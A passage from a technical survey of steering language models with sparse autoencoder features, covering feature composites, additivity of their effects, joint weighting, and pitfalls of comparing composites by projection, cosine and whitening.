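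The SDCV score also depends on how the SAE splits scale between activations and decoder vectors. Doubling a feature's activations doubles the difference but quadruples the variances, so the score halves. Normalising the decoder can therefore change the ranking. Dividing by a standard deviation instead of a variance would avoid this. SAE-CAA's ranking also depends on scale unless activations are measured along unit directions, but the ratio filter does not.

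SDCV also differs from the other methods in what it does with the selected features. It multiplies their activations by a factor $m$ on every text, leaves the other features alone, adds back the reconstruction error, and then takes the difference of means. Writing $v$ for the original difference-of-means vector and $S$ for the selected features, the result is

$$v_{\text{SDCV}} = v + (m-1) \sum_{i \in S} \big(\bar{f}_i^{\,+} - \bar{f}_i^{\,-}\big)\, d_i$$

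SDCV adds a composite to the original vector without removing anything from it. The composite's weight ranges from 9 to 99 for the values of $m$ that Zhao and colleagues tried. At the high end, the composite can dominate the result.

### Do these composites steer better?

Zhao and colleagues compared SDCV with plain difference-of-means vectors on Llama-3.1-8B, using 50 prompts for each of six concepts. Steering with the plain vector raised the share of outputs with the desired behaviour by 19 percentage points on average, and SDCV raised it by 26. SDCV's largest advantage over the plain vector was for political speech, where the increase was 36 points instead of 20. For the other five concepts, its advantage was 2 to 6 points, or one to three prompts. They also tried 35 combinations of $m$ and the number of selected features, settings that a plain vector doesn't have, so some of the advantage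 may come from extra tuning.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* tested whether SDCV could steer Gemma-2-9B-IT to produce seven kinds of discussion question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. A language model judged which kind each output was. At layer 31, SDCV produced the intended kind at least 94% of the time for five of them. For questions about scope, the rate was only 59.5%, compared with 25.5% when the prompt asked for them. The paper's own method did better than SDCV on most kinds. The table doesn't include a plain difference-of-means vector, so these results show that SDCV can steer well but not that the SAE improved the steering.

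Liu and colleagues do include that comparison. The composites here contain the features with the largest differences in average activation.

| Model and task | No steering | Difference of means | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1% | 63.6% | 68.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2% | 45.0% | 59.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, less toxic output | 62.8% | 67.9% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1% | 60.3% | 58.5% |
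| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5% | 42.5% | 46.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, less toxic output | 62.5% | 70.8% | 73.8% |

They also selected features by firing frequency, by a combination of frequency and strength, and by mutual information with the model's behaviour. Across all four selection rules, composites beat the difference of means in 20 of 24 comparisons. The four exceptions all involved knowledge conflicts on Gemma.

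This is fairly good evidence that composites can be useful for steering. It is weaker evidence about whether they explain the original vector, because these composites weight each feature by its average on one set of texts instead of the difference between its averages on the two sets. They may also steer more strongly. On Llama's sentiment task, where the composite had its largest lead, its fluency score was 3.98, compared with 4.37 for the difference of means.

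### Removing irrelevant features and adding missing ones

One can also use features to edit a difference-of-means vector instead of replacing it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, built vectors for five behaviours in Llama-3-8B-Instruct from only 50 pairs of examples each. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify every feature that was more active on the positive examples as relevant or irrelevant to the behaviour, based on the feature's description. On average, it classified 104 features as irrelevant and 7.6 as relevant. For a preference for short-term rewards, the relevant features included urgency and temptation, and the irrelevant ones included numeric values and expressions of gratitude.

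They then subtracted a composite of the irrelevant features. They also added a composite of about ten features that they had not found using the examples, but whose descriptions resembled those of the relevant features.

| Vector | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 45.6% |
| With irrelevant features subtracted | 49.2% |
| With missing features added | 52.8% |
| With both changes | 56.4% |

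Wang and colleagues found that, for corrigibility, adding missing features helped more than removing irrelevant ones. The success rate rose from 86% to 96% when they added more of the missing features and subtracted little of the irrelevant ones, but only to 88% when they did the reverse. The features that helped most would therefore not appear in a list of the original vector's features.

The subtraction is also imprecise. Wang and colleagues weight each irrelevant feature by its average activation on the positive examples, not by the difference it contributes to the vector. Subtracting the weighted feature can therefore remove too much and leave the vector pointing away from that feature. They also ignore features that are more active on the negative examples, though Conmy and Nanda found that such features could matter.

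### How much the composite recovers

The exact formula gives a way to measure what a composite misses. If $\hat{v}$ is the composite before any rescaling, the remainder is $v - \hat{v}$, and the share of the original vector's squared length that the composite accounts for is

$$1 - \frac{\|v - \hat{v}\|^2}{\|v\|^2}$$

If the composite keeps every feature, the remainder is the difference between the SAE's average reconstruction errors on the two sets. This can be large relative to the difference-of-means vector, even for an SAE that reconstructs ordinary text well. Suppose activations have length 100, the SAE's typical error has length 30 (9% of the squared length), and the difference-of-means vector has length 10. The composite recovers the whole vector if the average errors on the two sets are identical, but accounts for only 75% of its squared length if they differ by a vector of length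 5.

Part of the remainder may belong to features already in the composite, because a penalty on total activation shrinks their activations. Suppose the SAE assigns an activation of 2 to a feature whose true strength is 3. If the feature fires only on the positive texts, the missing 1 ends up in the remainder, but if it fires on every text in both sets, the shrinkage cancels when the means are subtracted.

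The remainder may also contain concepts for which the dictionary has no feature, and any features the selection rule dropped. Some of these concepts and features will reflect accidental differences between the two sets of texts. For example, Mayne and colleagues note that all their corrigibility prompts were about changing a language model, so their vector could include features for computer science. The size of the remainder doesn't show how much of it is useful.

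How much a few features can capture seems to depend heavily on the task. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma-2-9B-IT to follow formatting instructions that were missing from the prompt. For lowercase text, a difference-of-means vector succeeded 95.6% of the time, and two single features succeeded 91.1% and 92.2% of the time, although their descriptions had no obvious connection to lowercase. For JSON, the difference of means succeeded 97.6% of the time, while three features with JSON-related descriptions succeeded 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of the time.

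Xie did not combine the three JSON features, so a composite might have closed some of the gap. The difference-of-means vector also made every output begin with "fastjson". Putting that word in the prompt worked less well than steering, so the vector did more than produce one word. Steering with the remainder alone can test whether a composite has captured the rest of the vector's effect. If the remainder still makes the model write JSON, the composite is missing something that matters for the task.

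## Predicting what a combination does from what its members do

Adding two feature directions to an activation shifts it by exactly their sum, but the effect on the model's output need not be the sum of their separate effects. This is because the layers after the edited one are non-linear. Their neurons have thresholds, their attention patterns depend on the activations they receive, and their normalisation steps divide each activation by its size. Two features that each make a word slightly more likely can together make it much more likely, or no more likely than one does alone.

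### Interactions between two features

Let $g$ be a score computed from the model's output, such as a word's logit, which is the model's score for that word before it converts all its scores into probabilities. The interaction between two features is

$$I = g(\text{both}) - g(\text{first}) - g(\text{second}) + g(\text{neither})$$

If $I$ is 0, adding both features changes the score by the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect is greater than that sum if $I$ is positive and less if $I$ is negative.

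In the toy SAE, we start from the activation (0, 0) and add the formal direction (1, 0), the legal direction (0.6, 0.8), or both. The three scores below depend on the sum of the two coordinates.

| Score | Neither | Formal | Legal | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum itself | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Amount by which the sum exceeds 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The sum, capped at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

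The first score is linear, so its interaction is 0 even though the two directions overlap. *ORBIT* reports a cosine of −0.45 between steering vectors for concise and expert writing at one layer, so adding unit-length versions of both moves the activation only 0.55 along the concise direction. This is the sum of their separate effects along that direction, 1 from the concise vector and −0.45 from the expert vector, so there is no interaction here either.

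For small changes $a$ and $b$ to the activation, the interaction is approximately $a^\top H b$, where $H$ is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. Halving both changes cuts the interaction to about a quarter but only roughly halves the separate effects, so weak steering should be closer to additive than strong steering. Perpendicular features can interact because $a^\top H b$ can be large even when $a \cdot b$ is 0.

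### Removing features from real activations

Ma, Mei and Sala, in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far effects add in real models. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position. They kept a subset $S$ of these features and subtracted what the others contribute:

$$x_S = x - \sum_{i \notin S} f_i\, d_i$$

The experiment kept the rest of the activation the same, including the SAE's reconstruction error, then ran the remaining layers and recorded a score, such as the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one.

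Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of them, keeping each feature with probability one half, and fitted an additive model to 256:

$$a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

They tested it on the other 128. The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of the variation in the score that the best additive model leaves unexplained:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(S) - a(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\big(g(S)\big)}$$

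It is 0 if the effects add perfectly. $\mathrm{SAR}_2$ is the same quantity for a model that also has a coefficient for every pair of features, which raises the number of coefficients from 17 to 137.

With only two features, $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ equals $I^2 / (16\,\mathrm{Var}(g))$. In the second row of the table above, the variance over the four subsets is 0.152, so the residual is 0.81 / (16 × 0.152) ≈ 0.33, which means an additive model leaves about a third of the variance unexplained.

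Residuals in real models were much smaller. The main comparison tested three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) on six behaviours, including name copying, factual recall and subject–verb agreement, giving 18 settings. The median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so an additive model usually explained more than 90% of the variation.

Low residuals might only mean that the upper layers are nearly linear over this range, whatever parts one divides the activation into. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that span the same space and have the same total. For three contributions $\delta_1, \delta_2, \delta_3$, one such set is

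$$\frac{2\delta_1 - \delta_2 + 2\delta_3}{3}, \qquad \frac{2\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 - \delta_3}{3}, \qquad \frac{-\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 + 2\delta_3}{3}$$

The SAE's own features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 settings, but the size of the gap varied. In Mistral-7B, the medians were 0.022 for the features and 0.120 for the mixtures on subject–verb agreement, but 0.065 and 0.066 on number comparison.

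Each mixture in the example is a contrast composite, so the comparison suggests that effects add more reliably for single features than for random composites of them. Part of the gap may come from the feature strengths that the mixtures produce. Keeping only the first mixture leaves feature 2 at minus a third of its original strength, whereas the single-feature test either keeps each feature at full strength or removes it.

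Adding the pair terms improved predictions in every setting. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured scores rose from 0.978 to 0.996. The extra coefficients alone don't explain this, because replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen three-feature terms gave worse rankings in all 18 settings. Pair terms also helped with choosing a subset. The subset that the additive model rated highest fell short of the best one by 2.7% of the range of scores on average, and pair terms cut this to 0.5%. (PolySAE's pair terms are different, because they change the reconstruction instead of modelling the layers above.)

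Additivity also depended on the layer. For name copying in Mistral-7B, the residual fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. The residual fell between early and late layers in eight of nine comparisons, and it did so equally often for the random mixtures. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from having fewer layers above the edit.

### Why single-feature tests can mislead

Each fitted coefficient is a feature's average effect across many combinations of the others, which can differ from its effect when tested alone. So even when the residual is low, testing each feature alone and adding up the results may not predict what the combination does.

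In the second row of the toy table, formal and legal each have no effect alone, so adding their separate effects gives a prediction of 0 for both together. The best additive model instead predicts 0.675, with a coefficient of 0.45 for each and a baseline of −0.225. The actual score is 0.9.

Single-feature tests can also greatly overstate a feature's importance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few extremely large activation values put most of the variance along one direction. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction from several features whose other components cancel. For example, the contributions (1, 1) and (1, −1) add up to (2, 0). Removing either one leaves an error of size 1 in the second coordinate, but removing both leaves none there. If damage is the square of the second coordinate, each single removal does damage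 of 1 and the joint removal does 0, so the interaction is 0 − (1 + 1) = −2.

Delisle and Tan found signs of broken cancellation among the 50 features whose removal did the most damage. In four models, removing only the part of a feature's contribution outside the main direction reproduced 88–100% of the average damage, though this didn't directly test joint removals. Choosing members by how much damage their removal does is therefore risky. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features had no close match in another training run.

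Features with related functions may instead be redundant, as with the capped score in the toy table. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) cites a test of 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathways, in a model trained on cell data. Removing both features always had less effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately, with a median ratio of 0.74. The result may not carry over to language models, but a composite of near-synonyms is a likely place to find the same pattern.

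### Adding directions instead of removing them

Ma and colleagues also tested steering, where effects added far less well. They took 16 feature directions, each from a different layer, that earlier work had published for steering Llama-3.1 8B, with fixed coefficients between 0.34 and 1.12. They tried 1,024 combinations and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using half of the combinations for fitting and the rest for evaluation.

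| Model of the joint effect | Unexplained share | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| With pair terms | 0.39 | 0.78 |

Pair terms helped a lot overall, but results varied by subject. The additive model left 22% of the variation unexplained for engineering questions and 92% for chemistry. Pair terms improved the rank correlation in 10 of the 14 subjects and lowered it in the other four, although 100 questions per subject is a small sample.

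The steering and removal tests differed in several ways, and the study checks only some of the possible reasons for the gap.

| Possible reason | Evidence in the study |
|---|---|
| Larger changes to the activations | Halving the removals lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, but there is no matching test for steering |
| More members | With 384 sampled combinations, the steering residual was 0.26 for 6 directions and 0.78 for 16 |
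| More layers above the edit | Removals were usually less additive in early layers |
| Directions spread over 16 layers | None |
| Adding directions whose features may be inactive | None |
| Scoring accuracy instead of logits | None |

Larger changes are a plausible explanation given the approximation $a^\top H b$. But they may not be the main cause, because the published coefficients don't show whether steering moved the activations further than the removals did.

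The number of members matters in both tests, though the trend isn't smooth, since the steering residual was lower for 14 directions than for 10. The estimate is also imprecise. For the same 16 directions, it was 0.78 with 384 combinations and 0.64 with 1,024. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found a similar decline with steering vectors built without an SAE. The model expressed traits less as more were combined, and with four traits, most methods produced either no expression of the traits or their opposites. That decline could also come from overlap between the vectors or from their combined length.

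Scoring by accuracy can create interactions even when the effects on logits add. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 1 below that of the leading wrong answer, and two directions each raise the correct answer's logit by 0.6. Neither direction alone changes the model's answer, but together they raise the logit by 1.2, which is enough to change it. The interaction on that question is 1 when measured by accuracy, even though it is 0 when measured by the logit.

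This test also differs from steering with a composite direction because it spread the directions over 16 layers, while a composite adds all its members at one layer. Directions added at lower layers had already changed the activations that the higher ones acted on. The 0.64 is therefore a reason for caution about combining features, but not an estimate of how non-additive a typical composite is.

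### Effects that change with the text

The removal test fits a separate model to each prompt, so it doesn't show whether a feature's effect in one text predicts its effect in another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied this at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed one active feature from the SAE's reconstruction, recorded how the logit of every possible next token changed, and repeated this on up to 64 texts per feature.

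Removing a feature always changes the activation along the same direction, but the effect on the logits can vary because later layers combine that change with the rest of the text. Hoang and colleagues measured consistency as the average cosine between the logit changes $\Delta_c$ in different texts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{c \neq c'} \cos(\Delta_c, \Delta_{c'})$$

A feature that always pushes the logits in the same direction scores 1. The researchers also checked whether the changes stayed within a few dimensions.

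| Features selected for | SAE | Features with enough data | One consistent direction | Other low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a city's country | ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| Recalling a city's country | TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Recalling a city's country | Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |
| Copying, lookup, rules and translation | All three | 239 | 3 | 3 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 country features had one consistent effect. Inconsistent effects are less surprising in the second group of tasks, because a feature that consistently helps the model copy words should favour "apple" in one text and "car" in another.

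These counts cover one layer of one model, and many features fit none of the patterns Hoang and colleagues tested for. Their measure is also stricter than steering toward a single outcome requires, because it compares changes across the whole vocabulary. A feature that reliably raises the logit of "France" is enough for steering toward that word, even if its effects on thousands of other words vary.

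The finding is compatible with the low residuals in the removal test, because effects can add within each text and still differ from text to text. To predict a composite's effect on one kind of text, one therefore has to measure its members on that kind of text.

### Choosing weights jointly

Many methods set each feature's weight from that feature's statistics alone, ignoring what the other members already contribute. Morise's *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* sets the weights jointly, using a method called DESSIRT. The method describes a set of texts by how often each feature fires on them, then searches for the composite that would bring the model's firing rates closest to those of a target set, such as questions about causes.

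DESSIRT measures the distance between two sets with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, summed over features. For each feature, this is 0 if the firing rates are equal and grows as the feature becomes more useful for telling the two sets apart. When the composite is small, the change in distance is approximately quadratic in the weights:

$$J(w) = \sum_i t_i w_i + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}\, w_i w_j$$

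A negative $t_i$ means that a little of feature $i$ brings the firing rates closer to the target. $Q_{ii}$ describes how that benefit changes as its weight grows, and $Q_{ij}$ accounts for features $i$ and $j$ changing the same firing rates. If $Q$ is positive definite, the best weights for a fixed set of members are

$$w = -Q^{-1} t$$

If two features have $t$ = (−1, −0.5), $Q_{11} = Q_{22} = 1$ and $Q_{12}$ = 0.8, the best weight would be 1 for the first feature alone and 0.5 for the second alone.

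| Choice of weights | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $J$ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Each weight chosen alone | 1 | 0.5 | −0.23 |
| Both weights chosen together | 1.67 | −0.83 | −0.63 |

Adding the second feature at the weight that works best for it alone makes the composite worse than the first feature by itself, because the two together overshoot the target. When the weights are chosen jointly, the second feature gets a negative weight, even though a small positive weight would help if it were the only member. A negative weight in such a composite therefore doesn't mean that the feature represents something unwanted.

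DESSIRT builds the composite one feature at a time. At each step, it recalculates the existing members' weights for every candidate, then adds the candidate that lowers $J$ most. If a candidate's curvature is close to 0, its best weight can be enormous, so DESSIRT excludes candidates that would move the firing rates too far from those of a general set of texts. The approximation contains an unknown constant, so the user has to choose the steering coefficient by trial and error.

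To estimate $Q$, DESSIRT passes the composite back through the same SAE's encoder. This captures overlap at the layer where steering takes place, but not interactions in later layers. Morise checked later layers, but only for composites as a whole. With a composite added at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, the distance to the target at layers 20 to 31 was still a roughly parabolic function of the coefficient, with its minimum in a similar range. That supports a quadratic approximation for the composite's strength but doesn't test the individual terms $Q_{ij}$.

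It is also unclear how much the joint weights improve steering. On Llama, DESSIRT produced the intended kind of question more often than SDCV for six of the seven kinds, but the two methods also select different features. In another test, of safe replies to jailbreak prompts, a simpler version that ignores the quadratic term had the best overall score among the steering methods. Steering the same features with separate and joint weights, at equal length, would show what the joint weights add.

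### A procedure for checking additivity

A basic check of a composite with $k$ members needs only $k + 2$ runs per text.

1. Fix the texts, the layer, the coefficient and the score. A difference between two logits is a better score than accuracy, which has thresholds of its own.
2. Measure the score with no steering, with each member alone at the weight it has in the composite, and with the whole composite. Don't rescale the members, since that would change the effects being added.
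3. Add up the members' separate effects and compare the total with the composite's effect on each text. Averaging first could hide positive interactions in some texts and negative ones in others.
4. If they differ substantially, test every pair to find out which members interact.
5. Repeat the comparison at half the coefficient. If the gap shrinks faster than the effect itself, the composite may be close to additive at a lower strength.

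Suppose three members raise a logit by 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 on their own, and the composite raises it by 1.6. The separate effects add up to 2.3, so the gap is −0.7. If the pairs raise it by 1.2 (first and second), 1.5 (first and third) and 1.2 (second and third), the interactions are −0.6, 0 and −0.1. They account for the whole gap, and most of it comes from the interaction between the first two members, which may be redundant. One could then drop either of them and test again.

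A composite with up to about eight members has at most 256 subsets, so one can test them all. Larger composites require sampling, with separate subsets for fitting and evaluation. The sample must be large enough to fit the pair terms. In the removal test of Ma and colleagues, the model with pair terms had 137 coefficients. Pair terms improved the rankings in only 9 of 18 settings when they fitted this model to 160 subsets, but in all 18 when they used 224. Rankings are also more reliable than residuals. Across fresh samples of subsets, the additivity residual typically varied by about 14%, and the additive model's rank correlation by less than 0.4%.

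Running the same code with a linear function of the edited activation as the score is a useful check, because the residual should then be 0 up to rounding error. A larger residual points to a mistake in the code. The total variance should appear next to every residual, because a large unexplained share of the variance matters little if the combinations barely change the score.

No established cutoff separates additive composites from non-additive ones. If the gap is small compared with the differences of interest, the members' effects explain fairly well what the composite does on those texts. If the gap is large, the composite needs to be tested and described separately, even when every member has a clear label.

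## Comparing composites by projection and cosine

Checking additivity requires steering the model many times. Scoring texts with each composite or computing the cosine between two composites requires no steering and takes much less compute. Both comparisons can mislead when composites have many members, because adding features makes a composite longer and amplifies whatever the members have in common.

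### Scoring texts by projection

The raw projection score of a text is the dot product of the composite with the text's activation:

$$s(x) = v \cdot x = \|v\|\,\|x\| \cos(v, x)$$

Doubling $v$ doubles every score. A sum of $k$ perpendicular unit directions has length $\sqrt{k}$, so if activations vary equally in all directions, its scores have $\sqrt{k}$ times the standard deviation of a single feature's scores.

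Suppose we want to separate formal texts from casual ones, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Formal texts score 1 higher on average along a single feature. We compare this feature with two sums of 100 perpendicular features.

| Direction | Mean gap | Standard deviation | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of 100, each member separates the texts by 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
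| Sum of 100, only one member separates them | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The first sum is a 10 times better detector than the single feature, not 100 times better as the mean gaps suggest. The second sum is 10 times worse than the single feature, even though the two have the same mean gap.

Fixed thresholds have the same problem. If neutral texts have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0, a threshold of 3 flags about 0.1% of them when the standard deviation is 1 and 38% when it is 10.

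A composite's length does not affect the standardised gap, which is the mean gap divided by the standard deviation. It also does not affect rank-based measures, such as the probability that a random formal text outscores a random casual one, or the accuracy of a threshold fitted separately for each composite.

The length of the activation varies from text to text, so it can change the ranking. With a unit-length composite, a text with cosine 0.2 and activation length 50 scores 10, while a text with cosine 0.1 and activation length 150 scores 15. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes this problem in SAE encoders, which also use dot products. By its criterion, only 13.4% of the 64,450 live features in a standard SAE mainly encoded the direction of activations, and the rest mainly encoded their length. Later layers normalise that length away, so dividing each score by $\|x\|$ is usually sensible.

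Activations also have a large mean, which adds the same constant to every text's raw score on a given direction. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that activations cluster around a dominant mean direction and that feature directions are nearly perpendicular to it, with median angles of 90–94° across SAE families. The cosine of 94° is only −0.07, but if the mean activation has length 100, a single feature at that angle has a constant of −7, and a sum of 100 such features has a constant of −700. Subtracting the mean activation from every text's activation removes the constant without changing the gaps between texts or their ranking.

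Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. If $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, the standard deviation of the scores is

$$\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}$$

In that case, scaling composites to length 1 no longer gives their scores equal spread. To put the scores on a common scale, one has to divide each composite's scores by their standard deviation on the same set of reference texts.

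### Why sums of different features resemble each other

Take two composites, $v$ with weights $w_i$ and $v'$ with weights $w'_i$, built from unit directions that all have the same pairwise cosine $r$. Each pair of different features contributes $r$ to the dot product, and each feature paired with itself contributes 1, so

$$v \cdot v' = (1 - r) \sum_i w_i w'_i \;+\; r \Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i w'_i\Big)$$

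If the composites have no members in common, the first term is 0 and only the totals of the weights matter. For two sums of $k$ different features, the dot product is $k^2 r$ and each squared length is $k + k(k-1)r$. Dividing gives

$$\cos(v, v') = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

| Members in each sum | Cosine at $r$ = 0.01 | Cosine at $r$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
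| 100 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

At $r$ = 0.05, any two sums of 100 features that share no features have a cosine of 0.84. Finding that value for "politeness" and "legal language" therefore wouldn't show that the model represents them as nearly the same concept.

Subtracting one group of features from another of equal size cancels the component they share. For two groups of 100 features at $r$ = 0.05, the sum of all 200 has length 46.8, while the first group minus the second has length 13.8. If the features were perpendicular, both would have length 14.1. The shared component accounts for nearly all of the extra length in the sum.

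A balanced contrast has weights that add up to 0, so two balanced contrasts with no common members have a cosine of exactly 0 under this assumption. Unequal groups can make the cosine nonzero. For example, two contrasts with no common members, each with 60 positive and 40 negative members, have a cosine of 0.17. Common members affect the cosine much more. If the formal, casual and slang groups are separate and equal in size, "formal minus casual" and "formal minus slang" have a cosine of 0.5 for any value of $r$, so this cosine is not evidence that casual and slang are related.

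The shared component also affects projection scores if activations vary a lot along it. Suppose their standard deviation is 5 in that direction and 1 in every other direction, with $r$ = 0.05.

| Direction | Standard deviation of raw scores | After scaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum of 100 features | 112 | 4.6 |
| 100 features minus 100 others | 13.8 | 1.0 |

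The contrast has twice as many members as the sum, but its scores vary about an eighth as much. Most of the variation in the sum's scores comes from the shared component, so two sums of unrelated features would also give texts similar scores.

### Overlap in published SAEs

The value of $r$ for a whole dictionary is easy to compute, because it follows from the length of the average unit direction $\bar{u}$. For $n$ features,

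$$r = \frac{n\,\|\bar{u}\|^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

If the average of 16,384 unit directions has length 0.1, then $r$ is about 0.01. Papers seldom report $r$ for decoder vectors, so 0.05 is an illustration, and one should measure $r$ for the SAE being studied.

Zhang and Wang report the mean cosine between pairs of encoder vectors, averaged over hundreds of SAEs. They ranked features by dominance, the average share of a text's total activation that comes from the feature. The mean cosine was 0.056 among the most dominant quarter of features and 0.109–0.135 in the other three quarters. If the mean cosine is 0.12, two sums of 100 encoder vectors each, with no vectors in common, would have a cosine of 0.93. These values don't apply to decoder vectors, but they matter to anyone who builds a detector by adding encoder vectors.

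*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports cosines between related features in SAEs trained on text embeddings. Among the 231 pairs formed by 22 features for prefixes starting with "a", the median cosine was 0.1438 in an SAE with 32,768 features and 0.0084 in one with 131,072. If the mean cosine is close to the median, splitting the 22 features into two groups of 11 and summing each group would give two vectors with a cosine of about 0.65 in the smaller SAE and 0.085 in the larger one.

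Their theory suggests a reason for the drop. It predicts that a general "parent" feature can disappear as an SAE grows and return when the SAE grows further. While the parent is missing, its more specific "children" have to represent what they have in common, which would raise the cosines between them. Those cosines would fall once the parent returns and represents the shared part again. The similarity of two composites could therefore change greatly with dictionary size even if the language model stays the same.

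The training method also affects the cosines between features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compared these cosines within dictionaries and found that standard SAEs push features toward being perpendicular. An SAE that picks its active features one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next, had many more pairs with cosines well away from 0.

The equal-cosine assumption fails within a dictionary. Costa and Tolooshams found that when the encoder and decoder have separate weights, pairs of features that are often strongly active together tend to have positive cosines. The same pattern appeared in public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. People usually combine features that occur in the same texts, so the $r$ of a typical composite is probably higher than the dictionary average.

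Li and colleagues found larger groupings in an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B by grouping features that fired in the same 256-token stretches of text, without using their directions. One group fired mostly on code and mathematics, and another mostly on English prose. A classifier could then predict a feature's group from its direction far more accurately than it could from random directions. The directions also varied much more along some axes than others, and this unevenness was greatest in the middle layers. Describing the directions by a single shared component is therefore too simple.

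In a made-up dictionary with such groups, half the features concern code and half concern prose. The cosine is 0.1 between features on the same topic and 0.02 between features on different topics. Two sums of 100 code features each, with no features in common, have a cosine of 0.92, while a code sum and a prose sum of the same size have a cosine of 0.18. Balanced contrasts no longer avoid this problem. Two contrasts that each subtract 100 prose features from 100 code features have a cosine of 0.90, even with no features in common.

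That similarity is real, since both contrasts point from prose to code. It is misleading if the researcher meant to contrast something else. For example, the features chosen for "precise minus vague" and "technical minus everyday" might differ in topic in the same way, and that shared difference alone could produce a high cosine.

### Subtracting the mean direction

One remedy is to subtract the dictionary's average direction from every member before adding them up:

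$$\sum_i w_i\,(u_i - \bar{u}) = v - \Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\,\bar{u}$$

The correction depends only on the total weight, so it doesn't change contrasts whose weights sum to zero. If every pair of features has the same cosine and the dictionary is large, the correction brings the cosine between sums that share no features close to 0.

If a dictionary's features group by topic, subtracting the dictionary's average can create differences that weren't there. In the made-up dictionary above, the average lies midway between code and prose, so subtracting it makes the two groups look like opposites.

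| Two separate sums of 100 features | Raw cosine | After subtracting the mean direction |
|---|---|---|
| Both code | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| One code, one prose | 0.18 | −0.82 |

A cosine of −0.82 means only that code and prose lie on opposite sides of this dictionary's average; their original directions are not opposites. An SAE with a different mix of features would have a different average.

The choice of features to average over matters even more. If we subtract the average of ten drink features from each of them and then add the results, the sum is exactly zero. Subtracting the average of all food and drink features instead leaves a nonzero sum, but may remove much of the "drink" component the sum was meant to capture. Subtracting the average of any two different composites from each of them produces exact opposites, with a cosine of −1.

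Since real dictionaries have several directions of strong overlap, one could also remove the few directions along which the features vary most, but this risks removing more of the relevant signal. For example, the word-length direction that Li and colleagues found interfered with their comparison of countries and capitals, but it would be the signal in a composite about long words.

### Whitening

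Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in all directions:

$$x' = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. This gives all composites that have length 1 in the new space the same score spread, which solves the problem of unequal variation. Its effect on cosines depends on how one uses the composite.

A steering direction is a displacement, so whitening transforms it like an activation, into $\Sigma^{-1/2} v$. A detector has to give each text the same score as before, up to a constant, so it becomes $\Sigma^{1/2} v$. These transformations stretch the space in opposite ways. For example, if activations have uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1, whitening divides the first coordinate of a steering direction by 10 but multiplies the first coordinate of a detector by 10, and leaves the second coordinate of both unchanged.

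| Treatment | (1, 1) becomes | (1, −1) becomes | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No whitening | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Whitened as detectors | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0.98 |
| Whitened as steering directions | (0.1, 1) | (0.1, −1) | −0.98 |

As detectors, the two composites are almost interchangeable because the first coordinate dominates both scores. The 0.98 is the correlation between their scores across texts, so it can also be computed directly from those scores, without the matrix algebra. As steering directions, the composites are nearly opposite relative to the model's normal variation, because a step of 1 is small along the first coordinate but large along the second, where they point in opposite directions. A paper that reports a "whitened cosine" should therefore state whether it compared the composites as detectors or as steering directions.

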